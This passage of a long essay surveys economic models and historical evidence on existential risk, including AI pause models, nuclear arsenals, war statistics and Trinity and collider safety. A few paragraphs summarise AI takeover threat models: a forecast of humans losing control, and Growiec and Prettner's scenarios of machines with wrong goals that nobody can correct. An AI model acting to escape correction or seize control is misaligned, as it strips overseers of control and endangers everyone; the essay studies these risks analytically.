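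Good policy widens the range of ζ in which acceleration helps. Once people have started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the 2024 model as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 2, the threshold rises from 1 to 3. It rises because a single sacrifice protects against everything under way at the time. Testing waste water for new diseases works this way, since it costs the same however many laboratories are working with germs, but safety equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the effect, and they call the overall influence of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

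### Safety that runs on the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case of state risk in which acceleration is fatal. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to A times x, where x now stands for dangers that shrink as policies and protective tools improve. The policies and tools improve on a fixed calendar, so x = 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to the rest of technology. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls fast enough for survival. If acceleration makes A grow like (1 + t)^1.5, it falls too slowly. With a starting hazard rate of 1% a year, the total chance of catastrophe is 2% on the slow path. On the fast path, it passes 50% after about 1,270 years and approaches 100%.

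This does not contradict the argument about changing variables, which applies only if acceleration brings safety forward along with everything else. Treaties, regulation and experience may not speed up just because computers do. A good case for slowing down therefore depends on identifying something protective that keeps improving in the meantime.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out when a pause in AI development meets this condition. Gan combines state risk and transition risk with a stock of safety knowledge that reduces both. During a pause, transition risk stops, but the AI systems already in use remain dangerous. A short pause lowers the total risk if a month of research removes a large enough share of all the hazard still ahead to outweigh the hazard of standing still for that month.

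Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI progresses in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Under that assumption, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.119 from the cumulative risk ahead and adds only 0.002 through longer exposure to the current system. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already very dangerous and there is little later risk left to reduce.

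In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, or to 15% if the computers freed from other research are used for safety research. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, so that figure is not evidence that pauses work. The best time to begin a pause also depends on whether early safety knowledge remains useful. If half of it is lost as AI advances, and safety research on the strongest systems is three times as productive, the best time moves from the first day to month 9. The effect of the pauses AI companies made in 2026 would also depend on how productive their safety research was, which nobody knows.

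### Is there a time of perils?

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad examines how far and how soon risk must fall for the time of perils hypothesis to imply an enormous future. Even if risk fell to 1% a century, civilisation would last only another 10,000 years on average. A future of 100 million years would require a risk of about one in a million a century. The fall also has to come soon, because at a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving two more centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving fifty is about one in 70,000.

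The Kuznets curve supports a slower fall than this, about 0.4% a year in the long run. At that pace, the simulated hazard rate would take nearly 1,900 years to fall from its peak to one in a million a year, and another 1,150 to reach one in a million a century. Survival is still more likely than not, because the peak is low and the risk keeps shrinking after it. If the peak were ten times as high and the risk declined at the same rate, the chance of survival would be only about 1 or 2%.

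Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a fall, including that people will become wiser and that they will settle other planets. He doubts there is good evidence that wisdom is growing quickly enough, or that it can cut risk by several powers of ten. Settlements would help against asteroids, but asteroids are already a small part of the risk. Settlements would help less against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people into space, and self-sufficient ones may come too late to matter.

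The remaining reason is growth, which Thorstad considers the best of the three. But, according to an online *Summary* of his paper, he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology, so a society could consume less without becoming much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the criticism applies to an earlier draft and that the current model withstands it. In the current model, technology raises the hazard rate directly, which answers the objection as Thorstad put it. But they assume, rather than show, that people can buy enough safety. In the model, this means assuming that β is greater than α. Otherwise, even a society that spent all its growth on safety would not become safer. In the original draft, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size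 of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of that draft, argues that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. More wealth would then pay for more weapons. The Kuznets curve describes what a single planner would choose, even one who cares little about the distant future, but no such planner exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional economic standards.

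### How much risk would people accept for faster growth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill them. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. When to stop depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts v at 6, and people should stop when it reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk (10%/1%).

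If γ is 1, v rises by 0.1 a year, so people use the AI for 40 years. They become 55 times as rich, and the chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, they stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and the chance of extinction is about 4%. The hazard rate is the same in both cases and does not rise as AI advances. It falls to zero when people stop, but only because they can switch the AI off and face no state risk afterwards.

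The more cautious group (γ = 2) would not accept a large risk even in return for a singularity. Infinite consumption would raise their utility only from 6 to 7, so they would refuse any one-off risk above one in seven. With γ = 1, people would accept any risk short of certainty for the same reward. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, reports that Jones makes an exception for medicine. If AI could greatly lengthen lives, cautious people might accept more risk, because they would be trading one danger of death for another. Someone who expected AI to double the value of their remaining life by extending it would break even at a 50% risk of extinction. That reasoning ignores everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

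Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider risks that persist after AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy. They distinguish a machine with the wrong goals from one whose goals are right at first but which nobody can correct later. Suppose four things each have a 50% chance: machines able to do all human work arrive, they take control, their goals are wrong from the outset, and, if not, nobody can correct them later. The chance of disaster is then about 19%, and a third of it comes from machines that seemed safe when they took over.

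Such a disaster might give little warning. In one of their scenarios, a machine provides something people need only until a new technology lets it stop. The hazard rate would be zero for years and then jump, with no peak to observe beforehand. In another, the side effects of rapid growth build up gradually. If the machine ignores them and buys no safety, the hazard rate m depends on consumption C, which starts at 1. The paper gives three formulas:

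- m = aC^ε, in which the hazard rate can grow exponentially along with consumption
- m = ε ln C, in which exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard rate each year
- m = m̄(1 − e^(−b(C−1))), in which the hazard rate levels off at m̄

Growiec and Prettner use the last two in their calculations because those two are more conservative. Suppose that consumption grows at 20% a year and that each formula gives a hazard rate of 0.1% in year 10, with ε = 1 in the first formula and b = 1 in the third. The chance of extinction then reaches 50% after about 35 years under the first formula, 118 under the second and 695 under the third. All three make extinction certain eventually, because none allows the hazard rate to fall. If people could still correct the machine, Growiec and Prettner would expect it to take account of the risk and produce a Kuznets curve.

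They too find that the acceptable risk depends on γ. They prefer values above 1, which put an upper limit on the benefit of growth, and conclude that a planner acting for all humanity would give up a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build the machine. But they doubt that such a planner will make the decision. It may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take risks and face pressure from competitors.

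### Can defence keep up with attack?

Whether β exceeds α depends partly on defence, since safety spending has to gain on danger as both grow. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks to show that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment favours attack at first and defence later. An army too small to guard its whole border leaves gaps for an invader, but if both armies grow, the defender can eventually close them.

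To illustrate their reasoning about software, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently have a chance p of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, an average of 100p(1 − p). That is 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, and about 1 when p is 99%. If better technology raises p for both sides, the danger peaks and then falls, even if no one becomes richer or wiser.

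This result is encouraging for ordinary cyberattacks, but a catastrophe might need only one flaw. At p = 99%, the chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is still 63%, and it falls below 10% only when p reaches about 99.9%. The example also assumes that defenders can repair a flaw as soon as they find it. Nobody can update the human immune system that quickly, so the result may not apply to engineered germs.

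Delays in defence become more dangerous as technological progress speeds up. Suppose people always need five years to develop and distribute protection against a new weapon. If weapons double in power every twenty years, defenders face weapons about 19% more powerful than those they have prepared for. If weapons double in power every year, they face weapons 32 times as powerful. Near a singularity, defences could fall behind weapons simply because vaccination campaigns, new equipment and international agreements take a minimum amount of time. AI might shorten some of these delays, but only where machines can do the work.

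### The order in which technologies arrive

The order of inventions can matter more than their speed. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and a complete defence against it in year 50, with a hazard rate of 1% a year in between. The total risk is 26%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 15 years and the risk falls to 14%. If the dangerous technology is delayed by 20 years, with the defence still arriving in year 50, the risk is 9.5%. If the defence comes first, there is no risk. This is the argument for Bostrom's differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that such a policy may do more to prevent pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

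The same reasoning is also an argument for building superintelligence early. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observes that a well-disposed superintelligence could help people handle other dangerous technologies, while those technologies would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that the arrival of easily engineered germs carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and that of superintelligence a 10% risk. If the germs come first, people face both risks, for a total of 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and makes the germs harmless, the total is 10%. Developing superintelligence first is then safer, unless delaying it would let people reduce its own risk to below about 5.3%.

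An EA Forum post, *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, adds that a pause in AI research increases the chance of a dangerous stagnation. This is a reason to avoid a permanent pause. A temporary one adds much less risk, since ten years at a state risk of 0.1% a year raise the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

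## Has the danger risen since 1945?

Until the twentieth century, only nature could have wiped out humanity, so any rise in danger since 1945 has to be measured against the natural extinction rate. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because humans have never gone extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer a limit from how long humans have survived. If a constant yearly risk would have made surviving this long very unlikely, that risk is probably too high.

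*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000, the species would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore fairly confident that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and applying the same 10% standard to that record lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

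The figure of 1 in 870,000 is the least reliable of the three, because several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived. The highest estimate cited for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, corresponds to a slightly higher annual risk of about 1 in 560,000. But known natural hazards occur less often than either rate. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit about once every 6 million years, and the volcanic eruptions that scientists link to mass extinctions happen once every 20 to 30 million years.

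These limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history, so they don't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered germs. They do provide a baseline for judging how much such dangers would add to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative figure for today's risk, 0.1% a year, is 14 times the most conservative limit on natural risk and 870 times the tightest.

### Bigger bombs, then smaller ones

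The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much, and the Soviet Tsar Bomba of October 1961 yielded 50 megatons. The record yield had therefore doubled about every 17 months since Hiroshima. Nobody has exploded a larger bomb since, though if the trend had continued, a single bomb in 2026 would release more energy than the collision that probably formed the Moon. In 2021 the largest warhead the United States deployed yielded 1.2 megatons.

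The total yield of the American arsenal also rose steeply and then fell, as figures in the US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) show. The average yields below are those totals divided by the number of warheads.

| Year | US warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 0.03 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1.2 |
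| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.2 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 0.5 |

In 1960 the American arsenal alone had about seven times the explosive energy of all the world's nuclear weapons today. A year later its total yield had almost halved, although the number of warheads had grown by a fifth. By 1997 the average yield per warhead was just above 200 kilotons, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

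Measuring by yield exaggerates the improvement, because the area a blast destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of the energy released. Five 200-kiloton warheads devastate about 70% more ground than a single one-megaton warhead. Moreover, the main route from nuclear war to extinction is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The number of cities that burn may therefore matter more than the total yield.

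### How many warheads, and who has them

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated tally, estimates that the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen 83%, to 12,187, by the start of 2026. Most of that reduction took place in the 1990s. The US stock peaked earlier, at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

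The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the number available for use at about 9,745, about 130 more than SIPRI estimated a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. SIPRI expects the total to start rising within a few years.

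Governments keep the exact numbers secret, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) notes that warheads differ greatly in power. A count also treats warheads in storage the same as the roughly 2,100 ready for launch at short notice. If burning a few hundred cities would cause a nuclear winter, the fall from 70,300 warheads to 12,187 has made the worst case less severe but has not removed it. The number of warheads also doesn't show how likely anyone is to use them, since the only ones ever used in war came from the smallest arsenal in history.

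The number of states with nuclear weapons has risen from one in 1945 to five in 1964 and nine today. That growth is far slower than Shovelain and Turchin assumed for dangerous actors in general. If the number of nuclear states had doubled every two years, every country would have had the bomb by about 1960. It has doubled about every 26 years, and some countries, such as South Africa, gave up their nuclear weapons. Making bomb fuel is still hard and expensive, and treaties and alliances have discouraged many states that could afford it.

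Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs, compared with one when only the United States and the Soviet Union had them. Few of those pairs are hostile, but India and Pakistan are, and they fought in May 2025. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

### Near misses

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and ...". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction. On that assumption, even Kennedy's lower figure implies a risk of extinction that year of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

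But few years were like 1962. If we spread that one crisis over the 81 years since 1945 and ignore all other danger, the average risk is about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is above the tightest limit on natural risk, 1 in 870,000, but well below 1 in 87,000. Whether nuclear weapons have made extinction much more likely than nature did therefore depends on how often such crises occur and on the 0.1% figure, which is only an assumption.

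In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a Soviet missile attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert. The number of such incidents is a poor measure of how the danger has changed, because governments often keep them secret for decades. A lack of recent cases could mean that the world is safer or that recent incidents are still secret. A false alarm may also be partly reassuring, if it shows that people check before they fire.

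Either most of the near misses were much less dangerous than Kennedy thought the Cuban crisis was, or the world has been extremely lucky. If ten crises had each carried a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of avoiding war altogether would have been less than 2%.

### Has war become less deadly?

The wars of the past two centuries offer more data, but a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the death tolls follow a power law, and each doubling of the toll makes wars at least that deadly only about 31% rarer. Long quiet periods can occur by chance in data like these.

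Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but only once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether this "long peace" could be chance, he simulated many histories using the real starting dates of all 95 wars but drawing their sizes at random from the whole period. In 62% of these histories, some stretch was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though the simulations included no change in how wars arise. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another century before a real change could be detected from the numbers alone. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model that also included who fought, where and why might make a change detectable sooner.

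Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar result from 565 conflicts since the first century. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is 52%. When Cirillo and Taleb scale past death tolls to today's population, the average gap shrinks to 35 years and the chance falls to 18%, which is still unremarkable. They conclude that the data don't show whether the level of violence has changed.

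Other methods give different answers. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found shifts in the statistics of battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and again around 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found no evidence that wars have become smaller when measured by the raw number of deaths.

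The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, argues that the count of wars is only part of the evidence. Great powers and rich countries had almost stopped fighting one another, and the governments of rich countries no longer discussed attacking one another. Conquest of territory had nearly vanished, and armies had cut conscription. These trends make luck a less likely explanation for the peace, because a lucky run of peace would not by itself cause countries to cut conscription. Some of this evidence has weakened since he wrote. Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and has claimed large parts of its territory, and SIPRI's director describes a resurgence of war between technologically advanced states.

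Pinker also points out that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. The risk of extinction could therefore have risen even if ordinary wars became rarer. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, so any estimate for a war that kills everyone has to go far beyond the record. If Clauset's power law held all the way up to the present world population, about one in 27 wars at least as large as the Second World War would kill everybody, and a war that did so would come about once in 4,300 years. There is no good reason to trust that figure, because the law describes past wars, which mostly involved weapons that could not have killed everyone, and does not allow for people who would survive in remote places.

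### Laboratory accidents

Accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous germs are harder to count than wars, because there is no worldwide register and those responsible often have reasons to keep quiet. When anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

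Even a complete count of laboratory accidents would need careful interpretation. If the number of laboratories triples while each becomes twice as safe, accidents rise by half. Stricter reporting rules would also raise the count without making anything more dangerous. A count also doesn't separate minor leaks from grave ones. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so a thousand anthrax leaks would probably threaten humanity less than a single leak of a germ engineered to be both deadly and highly contagious.

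### Did the number of risks grow twelvefold?

*An Existential Risk Singularity?* tries to measure the overall danger by counting its possible causes. Before 1945, according to the post, only a few very unlikely events could have destroyed humanity. Bostrom's 2002 survey lists about 23 existential risks, many of which he and others expected to arise by the 2040s. The post concludes that the number of risks grows roughly twelvefold between 1945 and 2045.

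The rise to 23 is twelvefold only if the starting number was about two. If "a few" means four, the rise is less than sixfold. The later total also depends on how finely the list divides the dangers, and it includes catch-all entries for unforeseen disasters. A list for 1900 would have needed a similar entry, since people then had even less idea of what was coming.

The total also includes dangers that did not yet exist, such as microscopic robots that consume the biosphere. Nobody can build these robots, and they are on the list because people in 2002 thought they might become possible. The twelvefold rise is therefore partly a forecast, and that part isn't evidence that the danger had already risen.

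The number of recognised risks can grow without any change in the world. Large asteroids have hit the Earth throughout its history, but scientists did not propose that one had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. *Extinction of the human species* describes growing scientific awareness, over the past half-century, of natural events that have caused mass extinctions. A danger can also exist before people recognise it. Burning coal was already warming the climate in 1900, when hardly anyone would have listed it as a danger. A fairer comparison would take a fixed list of risks and ask when each became physically possible. Nuclear war would still count towards a rise since 1945, but asteroids and volcanoes would not.

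Even a perfect count of dangers would not measure their probability. Twenty dangers that each have a one-in-a-million chance per year add up to an annual chance of 1 in 50,000, which is less than that of a single danger at 1 in 10,000. A count of two in 1945 and 23 in 2045 does not show acceleration, since a straight line fits two points as well as an exponential. If the growth were exponential, the count would double about every 28 years, far more slowly than computing power has doubled. The post concedes that probability is much harder to graph than the number of risks, and that the Cold War may be an exception to the rising curve it sketches.

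### Does restraint grow with killing power?

All of these indicators leave out the possibility that people become more careful as their weapons become more powerful. Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, calls this the law of techno-humanitarian balance. He holds that a society with more powerful tools needs stronger cultural restraints to survive, and he expresses its ability to avoid destroying itself as a ratio:

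S = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

R is the quality of a society's restraints, T is its technological power, and f₁ and f₂ are functions he had not yet specified. If T grows and R does not, S falls. Better technology also protects a society against droughts, earthquakes and invaders, so over time its own actions become a larger part of the danger it faces. Societies that fail to develop enough restraint collapse, leaving those whose restraint kept up with their technology.

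His evidence is that weapons have become much more powerful without a matching rise in the share of people who die by violence. He estimates that the wars of the twentieth century killed between 100 and 120 million people. To allow for population growth, he divides each century's war deaths by the sum of the world's population at the century's beginning, middle and end. For the twentieth century this sum is 10.1 billion, so war deaths were about 1% of it. For the nineteenth he gives 35 million deaths and a sum of 3 billion, or about 1.2%, and he believes the share was higher from the fourteenth century to the seventeenth.

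The comparison is less favourable if he applies his own method consistently. World population was about 1 billion in 1800, 1.25 billion in 1850 and 1.65 billion in 1900. These add up to a nineteenth-century base of nearly 4 billion, of which war deaths were about 0.9%. On this calculation, the share rose slightly between the two centuries, while the number of war deaths roughly tripled. Clauset also objects to dividing by world population. Population has grown so much in 200 years that the division nearly always makes violence appear to fall, and there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to the number of people alive.

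A share of 1% in both centuries is still notable, because the second included machine guns, bombers and nuclear weapons. But the measure is insensitive to the event that matters most. On current population projections, the denominator for the twenty-first century will be about 26 billion people. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would therefore raise the share by just under 4 percentage points, about Nazaretyan's estimate for all deliberate killing in the twentieth century, including murder and political repression.

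The law is also hard to test, because Nazaretyan has no measure of a society's restraint apart from whether it survived. And if the pattern comes from the disappearance of societies that failed, it gives little reason to expect a global civilisation to survive. In the past, other societies could replace one that destroyed itself, but nobody would be left to replace a civilisation whose weapons killed everyone.

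In one of his examples, he reports that a mountain tribe of hunters acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. They soon wiped out the local game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. He considers the case unusual because the carbines came from outside, and the tribe had no time to develop the habits that normally develop alongside such weapons. This is a single second-hand account, but if he is right about the cause, faster invention would put every society in a similar position.

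### How little survival can prove

Humanity has survived the 81 years since 1945, which limits how high the hazard rate can have been. At a constant 3.7% a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 5%, so 3.7% is the upper limit by the usual 95% standard. That is about 32,000 times as high as 1 in 870,000 a year, but the record is too short to give a tighter limit.

Nor can survival show whether the hazard rate has been rising. The table compares several possible histories.

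| Hazard rate since 1945 | Hazard rate in 2026 | Chance of surviving until 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| Constant at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every 20 years | 1.7% | 64% |
| 1% until the Cold War ended in 1991, then 0.1% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Constant at 3.7% a year | 3.7% | 5% |

The probability of surviving from 1945 to today is 0.92 if the risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, and 0.64 if it started there and doubled every 20 years. Survival therefore favours the constant rate by only about 1.4 to 1, which would raise its probability from 50% to 59% for someone who initially thought the two equally likely. Survival is even weaker evidence on whether the danger has kept rising or peaked in the Cold War, because it is almost equally likely in both cases. Yet the danger today is 17 times as great if it has kept rising.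 All these comparisons also treat survival as ordinary evidence, although only survivors can examine it.

Waiting for better evidence would be dangerous. Humanity would have to survive until about 2080 before its survival favoured the constant hazard rate over the doubling one by 20 to 1. If the rate were doubling, it would be about 11% a year by then.

Smaller disasters provide more evidence because people survive to record them. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so the 3.7% limit also applies to nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the limit on extinction from nuclear war falls to about 1 in 27,000 a year. If one in ten would, the limit is 1 in 270. The record for newer technologies is too short to give even this much reassurance. A technology that has existed for ten years without a disaster could have a hazard rate of 30% a year and still pass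 the same test.

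## Could a physics experiment destroy the planet, and what does our survival prove?

Our survival since 1945 is weak evidence about the overall danger, but physicists tried to work out the danger of a few experiments in advance. Before the first atomic explosion, and before two particle colliders started up, they asked whether the experiment might destroy the Earth. Each disaster they considered would have spread by itself once it began, so the experimenters would not have had to supply the energy needed to destroy the planet.

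### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley about nuclear weapons, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the bomb, recalls that he did the calculation and found this incredibly unlikely.

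Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. Such a fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They reasoned as follows:

1. When two nitrogen nuclei react, they release at most 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
2. The fragments share this energy with other nuclei in the air, which pass some of it on to electrons.
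3. The hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so their energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.
4. At every temperature, the electrons radiate energy faster than fusion can supply it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the safety factor, stayed above 1, falling to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to the required temperature, and in a volume that large the electrons would lose energy even faster.

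The 1946 report conceded that some more complicated kind of burning was remotely possible, and it called for further work. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found that the report had overestimated it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that even if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fuses relatively easily, igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, or 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

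### Where "three in a million" came from

The best-known figure for the risk of the Trinity test is three in a million, which Goetz used to calculate how long life might last. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said that he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

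No such calculation is known. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no probability and no result from which one could be derived. In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

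If Buck's account is right, the figure is the risk Compton was willing to accept, not a measurement of the actual risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Goetz's estimate that life will last 33 million years would then be based on a threshold that someone remembered years later.

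### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

Colliders smash subatomic particles together at very high energies. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, some people feared that it would create black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a physicist who tried to calm this fear seems to have started another, about strangelets. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined both dangers and a third, vacuum decay.

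Vacuum decay would be the most destructive outcome. Physicists think empty space can exist in different states, and the present one may not have the lowest possible energy. If so, a violent enough collision might push a tiny region into a lower-energy state. The change would spread through the universe at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

One of Bostrom's four examples involves strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A strangelet could convert the Earth into strange matter only if four conditions held. Strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge. Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they would repel a positive strangelet.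 Jaffe and colleagues considered all four conditions unlikely.

Concern about black holes returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) explains that under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC cannot make black holes, because gravity between the colliding particles is far too weak. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space would allow the LHC to make them. But physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory strongly supports but nobody has detected. Even without Hawking radiation, quantum theory implies that a black hole formed from a pair of particles could break up into the same kinds of particles.

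### The cosmic-ray argument

The main empirical argument is that nature has already done these experiments. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis and colleagues make the comparison in four steps:

1. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on at 7 trillion electronvolts each. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to produce an equally violent collision, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.
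2. About 250,000 cosmic rays with at least that energy hit the Earth every second, which comes to more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed.
3. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Nature has therefore carried out the whole LHC programme on the Earth about 100,000 times.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so nature has carried out the programme there about a billion times.

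Suppose one LHC programme has a chance q of destroying the body where its collisions happen. The Earth's chance of surviving 100,000 such programmes is (1 − q)^100,000, which is below 5% if q is more than about 1 in 33,000. The Sun's survival lowers this limit on q to about 1 in 330 million. The limit for vacuum decay is far lower, because a decay anywhere close enough for its effects to have reached us would have destroyed the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred within that range. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹, which gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on its chance of causing vacuum decay.

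The comparison is imperfect, however, because cosmic-ray collisions produce fast-moving debris that might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider can produce slow-moving particles that stay. Ellis and colleagues answer this objection for black holes. The Earth and the Sun would stop electrically charged ones. Neutral ones might pass through both, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see many old white dwarfs and neutron stars.

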